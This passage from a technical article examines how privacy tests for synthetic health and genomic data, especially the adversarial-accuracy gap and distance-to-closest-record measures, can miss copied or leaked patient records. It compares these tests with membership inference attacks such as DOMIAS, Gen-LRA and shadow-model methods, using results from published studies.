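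2. Before looking at any result, choose the distance, the scaling and the number of records. Take the scaling from the training records, and count ties as half right.
3. Use equal numbers of training, held-out and synthetic records, as many as the smallest set allows. Report that number and the share of each full dataset it represents.
4. Compare the training records with the held-out records. If AA is clearly different from 0.5, fix the split before going further.
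5. If there are enough real records, set some aside and run them through the test as a pretend synthetic set, to see what gap arises without a generator.
6. Report Train AA, Test AA and both halves of each, along with the gap as Test AA minus Train AA.
7. Run the permutation test, shuffling the same groups that the split used, and give the p-value beside the gap.
8. Repeat with fresh synthetic samples. To compare types of generator, retrain each one on several separate training sets.

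## How much copying can a gap near zero hide?

With 1,000 records in each set, a generator could reproduce ten patients' records verbatim and still have an expected gap of only 0.007. The standard deviation from chance alone is more than twice as large, at about 0.016. Because the gap is an average over everyone in the data, a few badly exposed people barely change it.

### The gap for a given share of copies

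Suppose that a share $f$ of the synthetic records are exact copies of distinct training records, and the rest are fresh draws from the population. Both sets hold $n$ records, and the data are continuous, so two records are identical only if one is a copy of the other. Train AA then follows in three steps:

1. The $fn$ copies occupy the same positions as their $fn$ sources. Another $(1-f)n$ training records and $(1-f)n$ synthetic records have positions of their own, which makes $(2-f)n$ positions in all.
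2. A copied training record has a synthetic record at distance zero, so the adversary wrongly labels it synthetic. It mislabels the copy for the same reason.
3. For any other record, the nearest position is equally likely to be any of the rest. The adversary is right only if that position holds a single record of the same kind, which has a probability of about $(1-f)/(2-f)$. If the position holds a source and its copy, the two distances tie, and Yale's formula counts a tie as an error.

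Records without a copy make up a share $1-f$ of each set, so both halves, and therefore their average, are

$$\text{Train AA} = \frac{(1-f)^2}{2-f}.$$

In the held-out run, the copies behave like fresh draws from the population. Test AA is therefore 0.5, and

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{(1-f)^2}{2-f} = \frac{f(3-2f)}{2(2-f)},$$

which is about $0.75f$ when $f$ is small.

| Share copied | People copied, if n = 1,000 | Train AA | Gap | Gap if ties count as half right |
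|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 4% | 40 | 0.470 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.426 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column follows the simpler $f/2$ rule, which also applies if the generator adds a little noise to each copy. For small $f$, a third of the gap in Yale's version comes from ties that affect the neighbours of copied records. For HAPGEN2's 747 exact copies, Yale's formula would give a gap of about 0.26 instead of 0.19.

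In a larger dataset, copying a smaller share of the records is enough to produce a noticeable gap, but that share represents more people. With 1,000 records, the expected gap reaches two standard deviations at about 42 exact copies, or 4.2% of the records. With 100,000 records, it reaches that level at about 0.4%, or about 420 people.

Subsampling weakens the signal further, as in the HALO study. Meehan and colleagues found this with kernel density estimators fitted to images of handwritten digits. When they compared 10,000 generated digits with a subsample of 10,000 training digits, the estimators that copied most had nearest-neighbour accuracies closest to the ideal 0.5.

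### Copied outliers

If the ten copies are exact, a search for identical records will find them. That search will miss near-copies, and ten near-copies would produce a gap of only 0.005.

It also matters who the ten people are. A copy of a common record could describe many patients, but a copy of the only record with some rare combination of conditions points to one person. The average gives both copies the same weight, and an exact copy of an outlier has slightly less effect than a copy of a typical record. An outlier is rarely another record's nearest neighbour, so copying it usually causes no extra ties. Ten copied outliers would produce a gap of about 0.005 even under Yale's formula.

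Generators sometimes concentrate their copying on small groups. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025) cite two cases in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*. The variational autoencoder TVAE overfitted to the minority class in a medical dataset, and the diffusion model TabDDPM heavily replicated the records of certain demographic subgroups in Adult, a widely used dataset about individuals.

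Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of the training records and the generator copies half of it. The overall gap is again 0.007, but the gap within the subgroup is 0.33. A hospital worried about a particular group can therefore learn more by computing the gap for that group alone. In a dataset of 1,000, the group would have 20 members and its gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so copying half the group should usually be visible, but copying one person would not be.

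### When the two halves cancel

AA can be 0.5 even when the synthetic records don't resemble the real ones. If two real records are at 0 and 10 and two synthetic records are at 4.9 and 5.1, each real record is closer to a synthetic one than to the other real one, so the adversary gets both wrong. The synthetic records are only 0.2 apart, so it gets both of those right. The real-side half is 0, the synthetic-side half is 1, and AA is 0.5. If we swap the labels, so that the real records are the close pair, the halves become 1 and 0 and AA is still 0.5.

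*Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks* treats an AA of exactly 0.5 as a sign that two datasets are indistinguishable, which is safe only if each half is close to 0.5. Kenneweg and colleagues left the average out of their results because of this problem. Their MLP model for the 1000 Genomes data, for example, had halves of about 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. Classifiers trained on its output to identify a person's population reached only 57% to 66% of the accuracy achieved with real training data. Those trained on output from the combined model, which had a much worse Test AA of 0.785, reached 78% to 93%.

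In their October 2026 comparison of GPC with older models, Anand and colleagues also report the halves separately. Besides the RBM and the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), they tested a hidden Markov model (HMM), which links the hidden variables behind the SNPs in a chain, whereas GPC links them in a tree. The table adds the gap calculated from their figures.

| Data | Model | Real-side half: training | Real-side half: held-out | Synthetic-side half: training | Synthetic-side half: held-out | Gap |
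|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 Genomes | HMM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.008 |
| 1000 Genomes | RBM | 0.956 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| 1000 Genomes | WGAN | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.020 |
| 1000 Genomes | GPC | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.423 | 0.491 | 0.085 |
| UK Biobank | HMM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.924 | −0.001 |
| UK Biobank | RBM | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
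| UK Biobank | WGAN | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.783 | 0.773 | −0.004 |
| UK Biobank | GPC | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.538 | 0.469 | −0.028 |

The RBM looks almost perfect on UK Biobank judging by the averages alone, with a Train AA of 0.501 and a Test AA of 0.504. But the two halves of those averages are extreme, which probably reflects excessive scatter rather than the copying that Anand and colleagues suspect.

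On the 1000 Genomes data, the case against the RBM is stronger. About 4.4% of training sequences have a synthetic nearest neighbour, compared with 0.8% of held-out ones. A larger training set can't explain this, because it would bring real neighbours closer and so reduce the 4.4%. Yet the gap of 0.027 would pass the popular 0.03 cut-off. A proportion also varies less by chance when it is close to 0 or 1, so small differences there can be meaningful. With 1,000 sequences in each set, the difference between 4.4% and 0.8% would be about five standard deviations.

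Both components of the WGAN's adversarial accuracy are high. Anand and colleagues infer that its genomes lie largely apart from the real ones, which protects privacy but makes them less useful. This may overstate the separation, because the WGAN reproduced the main population structure well. With standardised genotypes, errors in rare variants alone could separate the generated genomes from the real ones.

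Anand and colleagues describe the HMM as an extreme version of the same failure, private only because it models the data badly. They present the HMM and the RBM as two ways an unusable model can score well on an averaged AA. The RBM does score well on this measure, but the HMM's averages are around 0.95, which would show that it is a poor model. The HMM instead scores well on the gap, which is close to zero on both datasets.

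Copying should lower both halves of adversarial accuracy on training sequences. For GPC on UK Biobank, the real-side half is slightly lower on training sequences than on held-out ones, but the synthetic-side half is clearly higher. These differences partly cancel when averaged, so the overall gap of −0.028 doesn't show that they have opposite signs.

### A few records copied many times

In *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) drew 2,000 training points from two interlocking half-moons and built a generator that repeatedly copied 20 of them with slight noise. These copies made up as much as 40% of the generator's output, and the rest came from a blurred version of the half-moons.

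The gap was not computed for this generator, but it can be estimated. A synthetic set of 2,000 would contain 800 copies, or about 40 of each source. Only 20 training records have copies, so the real-side half can fall by at most about 0.01. On the synthetic side, each copy shares a small disc with its source and about 39 other copies of that source. Its nearest neighbour is usually another copy, so the adversary correctly labels it synthetic. Only about one copy in 40 lies closest to its source, which lowers the synthetic-side half by about 0.01 as well. Averaging the two halves gives a gap of about 0.01, roughly the size of its standard deviation, even though two-fifths of the output is copied.

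The result changes if the copies lie closer to their source than to each other. If the records have hundreds of columns and the generator adds independent noise to every column, two copies of the same record are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the source. Nearly all 800 copies then have their source as their nearest neighbour, and the gap rises to about 0.2. But if the generator alters a record slightly and then repeats that altered version exactly, the copies are identical to each other and the copying is hidden again. If the copies match the source exactly, the source and the other copies tie as nearest neighbours, so the gap is about 0.2 under Yale's formula and 0.1 if ties count as half right.

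Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this dependence on siblings by examining each training record separately. They call a synthetic record a copy of training record $x$ if it falls inside a ball $B$ centred on $x$ that meets two conditions:

$$q(B) \ge \lambda\, p(B) \quad\text{and}\quad p(B) \le \gamma.$$

Here $q(B)$ is the probability that the generator produces a record in the ball, and $p(B)$ is the probability that the population does. The first condition requires $q(B)$ to be at least $\lambda$ times $p(B)$, and the second keeps the ball small. The half-moon experiment uses $\lambda = 20$ and $\gamma = 1/4{,}000$. The generator's copy rate is the share of its output that meets this definition.

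Such small balls contain too few real records to estimate $p(B)$ directly, so the method uses a larger ball with the same centre. This works only if the population is smooth at small scales. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that without a limit on the population's roughness, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the copy rate from any fixed amount of data. Their method needs many synthetic records, 200,000 in this experiment, but no held-out ones. It detected copying at every level they tried, from 10% to 40% of the output, and reported none for a perfect generator.

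### Copying in one region and poor fit in another

A generator may copy patients in one part of the data and model the rest badly. Suppose half the records are surgical patients, all of whom it copies, and half are medical patients, for whom it produces nonsense. Train AA is 0 for the surgical patients and 1 for the medical patients, averaging 0.5. But test AA is 0.75, so the gap of 0.25 still reveals the copying.

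Poor fit can still shrink the gap. If 10% of the output consists of exact copies, the gap is about 0.074 when the other 90% is realistic and about 0.054 when it is nonsense. When the rest is nonsense, the copies are the only synthetic records among the real ones, so most of them have a real nearest neighbour even in the held-out run. The adversary already mislabels those copies there, so its accuracy drops by less in the training run.

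Cancellation is a more serious problem for Meehan and colleagues' test, which ranks synthetic and held-out records by their distance to the training data. They therefore run it separately in different regions. They divide the training records into clusters of similar records, called cells, and assign each synthetic and held-out record to a cell. For each cell $\pi$ they compute a score $Z_\pi$, which is negative if the synthetic records tend to lie closer to the training data than the held-out ones do. The summary statistic is an average weighted by $P_\pi$, the share of held-out records in each cell:

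$$C_T = \frac{\sum_\pi P_\pi Z_\pi}{\sum_\pi P_\pi}.$$

For a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, one cell scored −8.54, a strong sign of copying, while another scored +3.30, a sign of poor fit. Averaging the scores can let positive and negative values cancel, which the division into cells was meant to prevent, so the individual scores need to be read too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this test to their half-moon generator, using the lowest score from any cell. With the data undivided, the median p-value was 1.000 when copies made up 20% of the output and 0.026 when they made up 40%. With 20 cells, these values fell to 0.093 and 0.000. But a perfect generator also had a median p-value of 0.035 with 20 cells, because the lowest of 20 scores will often look unusual by chance, so the threshold has to allow for the number of cells.

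Small cells also need enough held-out records. Meehan and colleagues had only 50 held-out images for each type of object when they tested BigGAN, an image generator, so they could use no more than three cells. BigGAN has a setting that trades variety for quality. At most values of this setting, $C_T$ was well below zero, while the nearest-neighbour accuracy for training images stayed near 0.5. The accuracy may have missed some copying, or the generated images may have been typical ones near the centre of a cell, which also lie closer to the training data than a varied held-out sample does. The second explanation is consistent with $C_T$ approaching zero as the setting allowed more variety. Also measuring the distance from the generated images to the held-out ones would help to separate the two explanations.

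A hospital can compute the gap separately for each cell of its data. Suppose 1,000 training records fall into ten equal cells and the generator copies the records of 30 people, all in the same cell. The overall gap is about 0.02, only 1.4 standard deviations from zero. In the affected cell it is 0.21, or about four standard deviations, which is convincing even after allowing for ten tests. If the 30 people are spread evenly over the cells, dividing the data only adds noise.

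Szatkownik and colleagues found both copying and poor fit in a diffusion model they trained on 1,000 small photographs. Most of its images were blurry or matched only the background colour and rough shape of a training image, but a minority were recognisable copies. Their method, PRIVET, detected the copies by using the closest matches instead of an average over all images. It fits a curve to the smallest distances between training records and uses it to estimate how improbable each synthetic record's closeness to the training set is. It then does the same for the held-out set and compares the two. Because PRIVET can score each synthetic record individually, it also helps identify which ones need checking.

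### Partial copies

A generator may reproduce only the sensitive part of a record. Suppose it repeats one patient's postcode, year of birth and HIV diagnosis, and fills the other 27 columns with new values. Anyone who knows the patient's postcode and year of birth might then learn the diagnosis. But three matching columns out of 30 barely change the distance between the two records, so the synthetic record may be no closer to that patient than to dozens of others. The gap can therefore stay at zero.

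A distance-based test detects a partial copy only if the copy is closer to its source than other records are. Suppose two typical patients differ in 12 of 20 columns, and a patient's nearest real neighbour differs in four. If the generator copies a share $s$ of the columns and fills in the rest independently, the copy differs from its source in about $12(1-s)$ columns. That is below four only if $s$ is more than two-thirds, so the generator could copy half the columns in a patient's record without the copy becoming that patient's nearest neighbour.

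Smaller shares are detectable in long genetic sequences, where even the nearest neighbour is often not much closer than an average person. Szatkownik and colleagues give the example of a sequence made from equal parts of two training sequences. Such a sequence is about half as far from each parent as unrelated sequences usually are, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

In an experiment with 66 sequences per set, where the gap was too noisy to be useful, PRIVET could detect a single altered sequence once 18% of its SNPs came from a training sequence. When 40% of the sequences contained copied material, 4.7% of the SNPs was enough. But the copied material came from training sequences that were already similar, so these thresholds may be too low for copying from a less similar sequence.

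Standardising the columns can help expose a copied field if its value is rare, but it does little to expose a common yes/no answer. A hospital can test a sensitive column directly by finding the synthetic records that match each training patient's postcode and year of birth, and checking how often they also contain that patient's correct diagnosis. It should then repeat the check for held-out patients, as in Francis and Wagner's analysis of the warfarin model. A higher success rate for training patients suggests copying.

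A generator can also copy a whole record but alter it so that the measured distance from the original is large. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of an image generator that applies a colour filter to its training pictures. The results are obvious copies to a person but far from the originals when compared pixel by pixel, so the researchers' own method would miss them. A generator trained on hospital data could similarly hide a copy by moving every date in a patient's history forward by two years. The intervals between admissions would be unchanged and might be enough to identify the patient.

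## Does a small gap mean that membership attacks will fail?

Membership attacks can still succeed when the gap is small. A small gap limits the average success of one simple attack, but an attacker can use other methods and may want to identify only a few people. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) attacked synthetic datasets that had passed similar distance-based tests. They could tell with high accuracy whether the generator had trained on certain records.

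### What overfitting guarantees

Yeom and colleagues proved a link between overfitting and membership attacks for models that make predictions. Their proof uses the *loss*, a number that measures a model's error on a record, and assumes that it always lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. The attacker computes the loss $\ell$ on a record and answers "member" with probability $1-\ell/B$, so a small error makes that answer likely. Let the average loss be $L_{\text{train}}$ on training records and $L_{\text{fresh}}$ on fresh records from the same population. The attacker then flags a share $1-L_{\text{train}}/B$ of the training records and $1-L_{\text{fresh}}/B$ of the fresh ones. The membership advantage is the difference between these shares:

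$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{\text{fresh}}-L_{\text{train}}}{B}.$$

The numerator is the *generalisation gap*, the usual measure of overfitting. If the average loss is 0.1 on training records and 0.3 on held-out records, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack has an advantage of 0.2. Overfitting is therefore enough to cause some leakage, provided that the loss is bounded and the attacker can compute it.

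This result applies to the real-side half of AA if we give a real record a loss of 1 when its nearest neighbour is real and 0 when that neighbour is synthetic. The attack then flags the records with a synthetic nearest neighbour, and it has little success if the real-side half is almost the same on training and held-out records. The result does not limit attacks that use other information.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that overfitting is not necessary for leakage. They designed a training algorithm that shares a secret key with the attacker and uses it to hide information about each training record in the model's answers to a few special inputs. Ordinary records almost never trigger those answers, so the average loss barely changes, but an attacker with the key can recognise training records almost perfectly.

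A generator could draw realistic patients from the population and encode a list of its training patients in the last decimal places of the synthetic laboratory results. The gap would be about zero, but the output would expose everyone on the list. No hospital would build such a generator on purpose, but the example shows that a small gap does not guarantee that membership attacks will fail.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

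Two attacks on 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones can both have an accuracy of 50.25% but expose different numbers of people. One recognises 100 training records with certainty and guesses the rest, so it exposes 100 people. The other does very slightly better than guessing on every record, so it exposes nobody in particular.

The two attacks look different if we examine only their most confident answers. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training records that an attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of held-out records it flags. With no false positives, the first attack can reach a true-positive rate of 1%, whereas the second would find almost no training records. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) that researchers should judge attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low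 false-positive rate.

The same objection applies to average distances. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) criticises DCR, the distance to the closest record, because it averages the risk over all records even though every individual needs protection.

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, turn distances into probabilities so that a data holder can examine the most confident predictions. They measure how far each real record lies from its nearest synthetic record, then fit one smooth curve to the distances of training records and another to those of held-out records. If the heights of these curves at distance $d$ are $f_{\text{in}}(d)$ and $f_{\text{out}}(d)$, and half the candidates are members, then

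$$P(\text{member}\mid d)=\frac{f_{\text{in}}(d)}{f_{\text{in}}(d)+f_{\text{out}}(d)}.$$

Across four datasets and six generators, this attack's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 97.5%. Memorisation may not explain all of this accuracy. On UK Census data, the attack was right 57.9% of the time against DPGAN, a generator with differential privacy, but only about 50% of the time against four generators without it. A difference between the two sets of real records would also raise the attack's accuracy.

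Pathak and colleagues' results at low false-positive rates also need caution. For TVAE on the UK Census data, they found no detectable difference between the distances of members and non-members, and the attack was right 49.97% of the time. Yet they report that it found at least 10% of the members at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The test included only about 85,000 non-members, so even one false positive would give a rate of about 12 in a million. Finding a tenth of the members with almost no false positives would also require clearly different distances. These records produced only 7 to 14 distinct distances, so the reported rates probably reflect how the software drew the curve between a few points.

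Low false-positive rates are still the right ones to examine, but measuring them takes many held-out records. A hospital needs 10,000 held-out records to base a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ten false positives.

### Attacks on data that passed distance tests

Yao and colleagues examined three tests that synthetic-data companies use. The DCR test measures the distance from each synthetic record and each held-out record to its nearest training record. The synthetic data pass if the 5th percentile of their distances is at least as large as that of the held-out records. The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) test applies the same rule to the ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training records. The identical match share (IMS) test requires the synthetic data to have no more exact matches with the training data than the held-out records do.

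The main experiment used three generators on each of three datasets: Adult, the UK Census and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. These nine set-ups produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. The simplest generator, IndHist, samples each column independently. BayNet models relations between columns with a network of probabilities, and CTGAN is a GAN for tables.

The attack relies on *shadow models*, which are generators that the attacker trains in order to learn how one record changes the output:

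1. Choose a target record and collect other real records from the same population.
2. Train 1,000 generators of the same type on samples of those records, with the target included in half of the samples.
3. In each generator's output, count the synthetic records that match the target on random subsets of columns.
4. Train a classifier to infer from these counts whether the target was in the training data.

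Yao and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 new synthetic datasets per target, half of them from generators trained with the target. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a dataset made with the target than to one made without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. For each set-up they attacked 100 records, chosen because outliers like these are likely to be vulnerable.

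In seven of the nine set-ups, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. The exceptions were BayNet on the census data, where 12% of the datasets failed at least one test, and BayNet on the bank data, where 0.4% did. In most set-ups, the attack still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on a substantial share of the targets and at least 0.8 on some. Excluding the failed datasets made no real difference to the attack's success for BayNet on the census data.

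Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records for BayNet on Adult to find out whether only outliers were at risk. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. With 1,000 test datasets per record, chance gives the AUC a standard deviation of only about 0.02, which is too small to explain these results. Every dataset in this audit passed all three tests, and changing the DCR test's percentile to any value from 0 to 10 made no difference.

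The most exposed record in the nine set-ups shows how a distance test can miss an obvious leak. It belonged to the only person in Adult whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN trained on that record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained the value, compared with none when it trained without the record. Checking for the value gave an attacker an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the shadow-model attack's 0.94. The synthetic records with that value differed from the real record in other columns, and other synthetic records were closer to it.

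Diffusion models gave similar results. Yao and colleagues trained ten models with TabDDPM and ten with ClavaDDPM, which can also generate several linked tables, and produced one synthetic dataset from each. All 20 datasets passed the DCR test. For each model, they ran the attack on 200 training records and 200 records from outside the training set, and counted how many training records it flagged before its first false positive.

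An attacker with only the synthetic data from the target model found more than 5% of the training records in most cases and more than 10% in some. With access to the model itself, the attacker found more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and over half of the ClavaDDPM models. Finding 5% means the attack's ten highest scores all belonged to training records, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. But each model was tested on only 200 non-members, which is too few for zero false positives to prove that the false-positive rate is below 1%.

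### Can the average distance rank the risks?

Some developers also use the average DCR as a continuous score and treat a larger distance as better privacy. If that were right, the average should have a strong negative correlation with the attack's success. Yao and colleagues found the following correlations for the diffusion models:

| Generator | Attacker has synthetic data only | Attacker also has the model |
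|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

None of these results supports using average DCR as a privacy score, but each is based on only ten models. With so few, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected.

For BayNet on Adult, the AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 across targets and had no relation to the average distance in the datasets used to attack each target. This was almost inevitable, because the training sets for different targets differed by at most a couple of records in 1,000, so the average distance could hardly change. The comparison shows that an average over a dataset cannot identify which people are exposed, but it does not test whether the average can distinguish a leaky generator from a safe one.

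### How far does this apply to the gap?

Yao and colleagues did not test the AA gap, which might have flagged some of the datasets that passed the DCR test. The DCR test compares synthetic records with held-out ones, so a generator can pass because it fits the data poorly and produces records far from all real ones. The AA gap compares both training and held-out records with the same generator's output, which removes much of the effect of poor fit.

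However, the gap shares DCR's other main weakness because it averages over all records. In the audit of 1,000 training records, 54 had an AUC of at least 0.8. Even if the synthetic data had contained near-copies of all 54, the gap would have been only about 0.027, or 1.7 standard deviations from zero. Most of those records probably left fainter traces than a near-copy.

Distance is also a poor way to detect a leak in a single column. Standardising the columns would help with the Dutch record, because a mismatch on such a rare value would add about 1,000 to the squared distance. The synthetic record with that value might then become the person's nearest neighbour, but that would still change the label of only one real record in 1,000.

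Membership attacks can succeed even when the gap is small. Yelmen and colleagues' Wasserstein GAN had a gap of only 0.03, but an attacker with access to part of the model could still identify some training genomes fairly reliably. Attacks in the HALO study did little better than chance, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because they used the same distance measure as the gap and would miss many of the same leaks.

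### Leaks that distance measures do detect

In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, first released in December 2025, Plasencia Palacios and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about distance measures. Five of the nine authors work at Aindo, a synthetic-data company in Trieste. The team created leaks of known size and checked whether common measures responded. In the simplest experiment, they mixed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training records into real records from outside the training set, and used the result as the "synthetic" data.

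They also made a generator leak by overfitting it. They trained RealTabFormer, which uses the language model GPT-2 to generate tables, until its loss on held-out data had risen to twice its lowest value. The experiments used Adult, Texas hospital records and the 1940 US census.

Besides IMS and DCR, they tested several attacks that need only the synthetic data and some knowledge about real people:

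- The singling-out attack guesses a combination of values that only one real person has.
- The linkability attack tries to match two parts of the same person's record.
- Two attribute attacks predict a missing field, one with a machine-learning model and the other from the nearest synthetic record.
- GTCAP measures how often people who match on known fields also share a sensitive value.
- DOMIAS is a membership attack that compares densities.

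The table gives the scores, most of them on a scale where 0 means no detected risk and 1 is the maximum.

| Measure | Full leak: Adult | Full leak: Texas | Full leak: Census | Overfitted: Adult | Overfitted: Texas | Overfitted: Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| DCR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Singling out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
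| DOMIAS | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Linkability | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Attribute, machine learning | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Attribute, nearest record | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GTCAP | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Most measures rose roughly in proportion to the leak. DCR stayed within 0.01 of zero when there was no leak and reached 1 when the data contained only training records. It also responded to the overfitted RealTabFormer on the Texas data, where exact matches were rare and IMS scored only 0.02. Averaging DCR over several neighbours made it less sensitive than using only the nearest one.

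The results for other generators were less clear. When synthpop overfitted the Texas data, DCR did not change, and the results of most attacks hardly changed either. Two generators with differential privacy produced such poor data that we can learn little about the measures from their low scores.

Attacks can also fail when members are easy to identify. On the Texas data, DOMIAS scored only 0.03 even though the supposedly synthetic data consisted entirely of training records, so anyone could have identified the members by looking for exact matches.

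### How both findings can hold

The two experiments involved leaks of very different sizes. The smallest deliberate leak exposed 20% of the training records word for word. The formula for copied fractions gives a gap of about 0.14 for such a leak, which would be easy to detect with 1,000 records. Yao and colleagues looked for the influence of one record among 1,000, often without any copy of it. A distance measure can detect the first kind of leak and miss the second.

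The attacks differed too. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues found strong correlations between distance measures and attacks, but they left out attacks that train shadow models, arguing that these need too much computing power and knowledge of the generator to be realistic. They cite the EU's data protection law, under which the relevant means are those an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use. They also measured the correlations in experiments where they increased the leak in steps. Any two measures that rise with the leak will correlate strongly, even if they rank two slightly leaky generators differently.

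Their objection to shadow models has some merit. Ward and colleagues similarly point out that a data holder can obstruct these attacks by not revealing which generator it used. But an attacker who knew that the target was the only plausible Dutch-born candidate could find the Dutch record without shadow models, using only the published table.

When Plasencia Palacios and colleagues removed the most unusual records from the Texas data and retrained the generator, most attacks had little success, but DCR still gave clearly higher scores to overfitted models. DCR detected overfitting that affected many ordinary records, while the attacks depended more on a few unusual ones, so a hospital has reason to measure both DCR and attack success.

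### Using real data to map the population

The gap uses held-out records only as a comparison group. van Breugel and colleagues use a further set of real records, the reference set, to estimate how common each kind of record is in the population. Their attack, DOMIAS, scores a candidate record $x$ by the ratio

$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)},$$

where $p_G$ is the density of the synthetic data at $x$ and $p_R$ is the density of the reference data. A high ratio means that the generator produces records like $x$ more often than the population does, as it would if it had overfitted to that record.

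For example, a patient with a common profile may have many synthetic neighbours, but if the profile is just as common in the reference data, the ratio is about 1. A patient with a rare profile may have only a few synthetic neighbours and still have a ratio of 10, because the reference data contain hardly any similar people. An attack based only on the density of the synthetic data would flag the first patient and not the second. Unlike nearest-neighbour distances, the ratio also stays the same if we change the scale of a variable, such as by replacing income with its logarithm, because the change affects both densities equally.

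Van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on synthetic data that TVAE generated from heart-failure records. Half of the candidates were training records. When the attacker flagged the highest-scoring 20% of candidates as training records, 86.2% of the flags were correct, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier attack. DOMIAS was especially successful against a small cluster of patients who took a particular type of blood-pressure medicine. Under most of the earlier attacks, these patients wrongly appeared safer than the rest.

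Most of the improvement came from the reference data, which remained useful even when drawn from a moderately different population. In a separate test on housing data, knowing only the mean and standard deviation of one column improved the attack. Publishing more synthetic records also helped the attacker. Larger training sets brought average success close to chance, although a few records might still be at risk. Van Breugel and colleagues warn against treating a failed DOMIAS attack as a certificate of privacy.

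### Combining evidence from several neighbours

A generator may produce several records that each resemble a patient a little without producing one close copy. The attack that Ward and colleagues propose, Gen-LRA, adds up this evidence. It estimates the population density from a reference set $R$, then adds the candidate $x$ to that set and estimates the density again. If the second estimate explains the nearby synthetic records better, $x$ was probably in the training data. Call the first estimate $q$ and the second $q_x$. If $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ are the $k$ synthetic records nearest to $x$, the score is

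$$\log\frac{q_x(s_1)}{q(s_1)}+\cdots+\log\frac{q_x(s_k)}{q(s_k)}.$$

A synthetic record adds most to the score if it lies close to $x$ in a region where the reference set has few records. Very distant synthetic records would only add noise, so the attack excludes them. The default value of $k$ is 10.

Ward and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 40 columns and 500 records in each set. Some of the synthetic records were training records with random noise of width ρ added to every column, and the rest were fresh draws from the population. When half were noisy copies and ρ was below about 0.7, Gen-LRA, DOMIAS and a simple distance attack all had an AUC of about 0.69. Between 0.7 and 1.5, DOMIAS and the distance attack lost most of their power, while Gen-LRA with ten neighbours remained much more successful. Above 1.5, every attack fell to chance.

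The gap would probably fail in the middle range too. At ρ = 1, a noisy copy is about 6.3 units from its source, roughly the distance from a typical record to its nearest unrelated neighbour in a set of 500, so the copy is often not the source's nearest neighbour. Yet when all the synthetic records were such copies, Gen-LRA had an AUC of about 0.81 and found about 40% of the training records without a false positive. That was about twice as many as the distance attack found and four times as many as DOMIAS found.

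Ward and colleagues also ran nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, which they made from 35 real datasets using nine types of generator. Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any other attack. It doesn't require access to the generator, so a hospital can run it on the exact file it plans to release, but the hospital has to set aside enough real records for both a reference set and a held-out set.

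### Training the generator twice

Shadow-model attacks are often too expensive for routine use. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, needed 1,200 generators to attack a single record, and 20 to 74 times as much additional data as a generator trained on. Their cheaper method, ReMIA, trains only two generators:

1. Divide the real records at random into two equal groups, with an optional third group that both generators will share.
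2. Train one generator on the first group and the other on the second, adding the shared records to both, and produce a synthetic dataset from each.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart.
4. Use the classifier to guess which generator trained on each real record in the first two groups.

If the guesses are right more often than chance, each generator's output contains information about its own training records. Each record in the two groups is used to train one generator and held out from the other, so the design includes its own control. The extra data ReMIA needs is at most the size of one training set. It assesses the type of generator rather than one particular file, and an outside attacker would rarely have both synthetic datasets.

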